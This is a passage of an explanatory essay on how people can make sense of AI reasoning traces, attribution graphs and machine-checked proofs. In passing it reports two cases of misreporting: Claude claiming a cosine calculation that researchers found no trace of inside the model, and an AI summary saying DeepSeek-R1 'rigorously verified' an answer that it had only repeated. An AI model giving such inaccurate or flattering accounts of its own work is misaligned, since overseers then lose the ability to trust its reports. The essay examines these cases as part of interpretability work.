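No model did well on everything. Those with short, tidy traces tended to leave out steps that a weaker model needed, and the three most helpful models were among the wordiest. Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models produce less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39), but that looks shaky. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer utility. The overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17.

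The connection with length is stronger (0.68), and it is a problem for human readers. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or word fragments), while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about two minutes to read an average trace from the first and about 18 minutes for one from the second. People, unlike small language models, can get bored or lose their place in a long text. The study included no human readers, so it is unclear whether the traces that helped weak models most would also help people.

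The researchers also tested whether a weak model could tell correct traces from incorrect ones. When they inserted errors into mathematical traces, the weak model's warnings were more often correct on traces from models that ranked high on transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90). For the science questions, the connection disappeared once they accounted for length. The researchers think the weak model didn't know enough science to check the facts, however clearly the trace set out the steps. A borrower who doesn't know tax law would have the same problem reading a trace about it.

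### Tools that divide a trace into parts

If a trace is hard to read because it is long and poorly structured, software could add structure. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving a final answer. Readers can expand each phase's one-sentence summary to see smaller parts and then the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them as a timeline.

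Eighteen people used both versions of the tool and the plain text, with a different problem for each. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the tool; the median score was 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the plain text. Their median workload rating was 12.5 out of 100 with the blocks and 20.5 with the plain text, a statistically significant difference. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the tool's versions.

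But the tool didn't make people significantly faster, and it didn't help them judge whether the model's answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to show a benefit. In one, a girl sold 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and people could work out the total without reading the trace.

Some of the improvement in understanding came from the tool displaying the answer. When people estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the tool, which showed this share on the screen. Showing the share is still useful, because the amount of checking surprised several participants. For a question about the number of years between 1410 and 1422, checking took up 88% of the steps.

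Chen and colleagues built a tool that also looks for errors. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows. A diagram marks suspected errors in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

In one session, a mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation. The final answer had a red outline, which meant it relied on an earlier mistake. She followed the links back to a subtraction step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

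The 16 people who tried the tool gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. None of them did the same tasks with plain text, so their ratings don't show that the tool improved their understanding. On 13 traces marked up by hand, the error detector found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its warnings were right. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were right. The researchers accepted more false alarms because a missed error could leave the user searching the whole trace.

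The diagrams that replaced the long text could also become overloaded with lines. One participant said that when one step influenced many others, it was impossible to tell which points the lines connected.

### From a short prompt to a graph

A readable trace may still not reflect the model's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated a cosine, but the researchers found no evidence of the calculation inside the model. To find out what a model does, researchers can build an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led to one output and how they influenced each other. One example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is an unfinished sentence that should end with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly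 added "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas.

The model's own neurons are poor units for such a graph because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network whose features are easier to interpret. It learns to reproduce the neurons' combined output in each layer of the model while using as few features as possible. Training minimises

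Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where yₗ is the real output of layer l and ŷₗ is the reconstruction. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate, which is the fidelity trade-off again. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

In tests on a smaller model, the reconstruction built from these features chose the same next token as the original only half the time, although the test left out the easiest cases. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the features fall short and copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The reconstruction then gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph doesn't show why the model moved a particular piece of information.

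The next step is to draw the graph. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is on this prompt and w is the weight of its connection to t. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to an Austin feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Adding up all the arrows into a feature gives its total input. This is the same sum of products as in the bank's points formula, but with many more terms.

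Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program therefore removes the points and arrows that contribute least to the output. The usual settings remove about 90% of the points and lose 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, too many for anyone to take in at once.

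People do most of the remaining work. They read examples of text that activate each feature, then label the feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a program had suggested, but generally found human labels more reliable. People then group features that do the same job. For instance, when a model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one unit because only the word's first letter mattered here, though the differences between the features might matter on another prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

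After grouping, the Dallas graph fits in a small diagram. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram also includes a more direct path. These groups are chunks made for the reader, much like the defined concepts in the alien experiments, but with the advantage that readers already know names such as "Texas".

The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement version. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated a group for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted.

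Other tests fit the graph less closely. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the size of the total and another that worked out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

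### What a graph costs

Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. These estimates came from the people who invented the method, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

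Each graph also explains only one token of output. The AI tutor's answers averaged 442 words, so explaining one of them, at three hours a graph and one graph per word, would take more than 1,300 hours. Nobody would graph every word, since most are of little interest. But someone first has to choose which words to examine, and a misleading answer may contain no single word that stands out.

The time it takes to study a graph also affects who can use the method. A researcher with a specific question about one output can justify an afternoon's work, but a loan officer can't spend three hours on each applicant. The officer can use the graph only if somebody else has studied it and written a short account, which has the same limits as any other short explanation.

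### When a machine summarises for the reader

Another language model could help readers follow these explanations. Anthropic suggests that people may need AI's help to make sense of the graphs, and *ReTrace* already uses a model this way with text. A model can read 5,000 words in seconds, divide them into parts and point to the place where the answer first appears. But the reader then depends on the model that described the work as well as the one that did it.

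An example in *ReTrace* shows how a summary can make a model's checking look better than it does in the full trace. DeepSeek-R1 had to work out how much more money a girl needed for a $100 wallet when she already had $50 and her family was giving her $45. The model soon found the answer, $5, and then did much the same addition several more times. According to the summary, the model "rigorously verified" its answer through multiple methods. The summary also labels one of the repeated calculations "Correction", although that calculation corrected nothing.

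A summary could also drop the words "but I'm not sure" from the baseball trace. This would be a serious loss, because readers need expressions of doubt to decide which claims to check. Readers can recover these words if each sentence of the summary links to the original text, as in both tools for reading traces, but not if they use a chat product that shows only the summary.

Summaries of a graph can fail in similar ways. A program that labels features from examples may choose a label that is too broad, or merge two features whose difference matters on the prompt being explained. A machine may also draw the wrong conclusion from good labels. In the auditing games, an agent with a relevant label still asked the wrong questions.

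Some summaries lead to predictions that people can test without trusting the person or program that wrote them. If "Texas" is the right label for a group of features, replacing the group with one for California should change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The statement that a model "rigorously verified" its answer doesn't lead to any prediction so definite, and people can check it only by reading the trace.

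### Checked proofs and understood ones

Mathematics offers much stronger checks than this. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. When an AI writes a proof in Lean, people have to check that the formal statement says what they intended, but they can then be certain that the theorem is true without following the argument or understanding why it is true.

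Sometimes the check is so simple that it doesn't even need a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps made of polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant of a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around each point. For this map it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which takes (u, v) to (u − v², v). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

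*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao, discussed a counterexample found with the AI model Fable in July 2026. It shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A person can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The map therefore can't have the inverse that the conjecture requires.

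Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the counterexample. This suggests that the counterexample works because of some underlying structure, which the check doesn't have to reveal. Someone could check every term and still not know how to find the polynomials, which of their properties are essential, or how to construct another example. Explaining these things is separate work that can begin after everyone agrees the result is correct.

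Lean can verify a proof because the theorem has an exact statement. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of what makes financial advice good, so a borrower who asks a chatbot about a refused loan can't check the answer the same way. The borrower can confirm some of the facts, but has to understand the rest or take it on trust.
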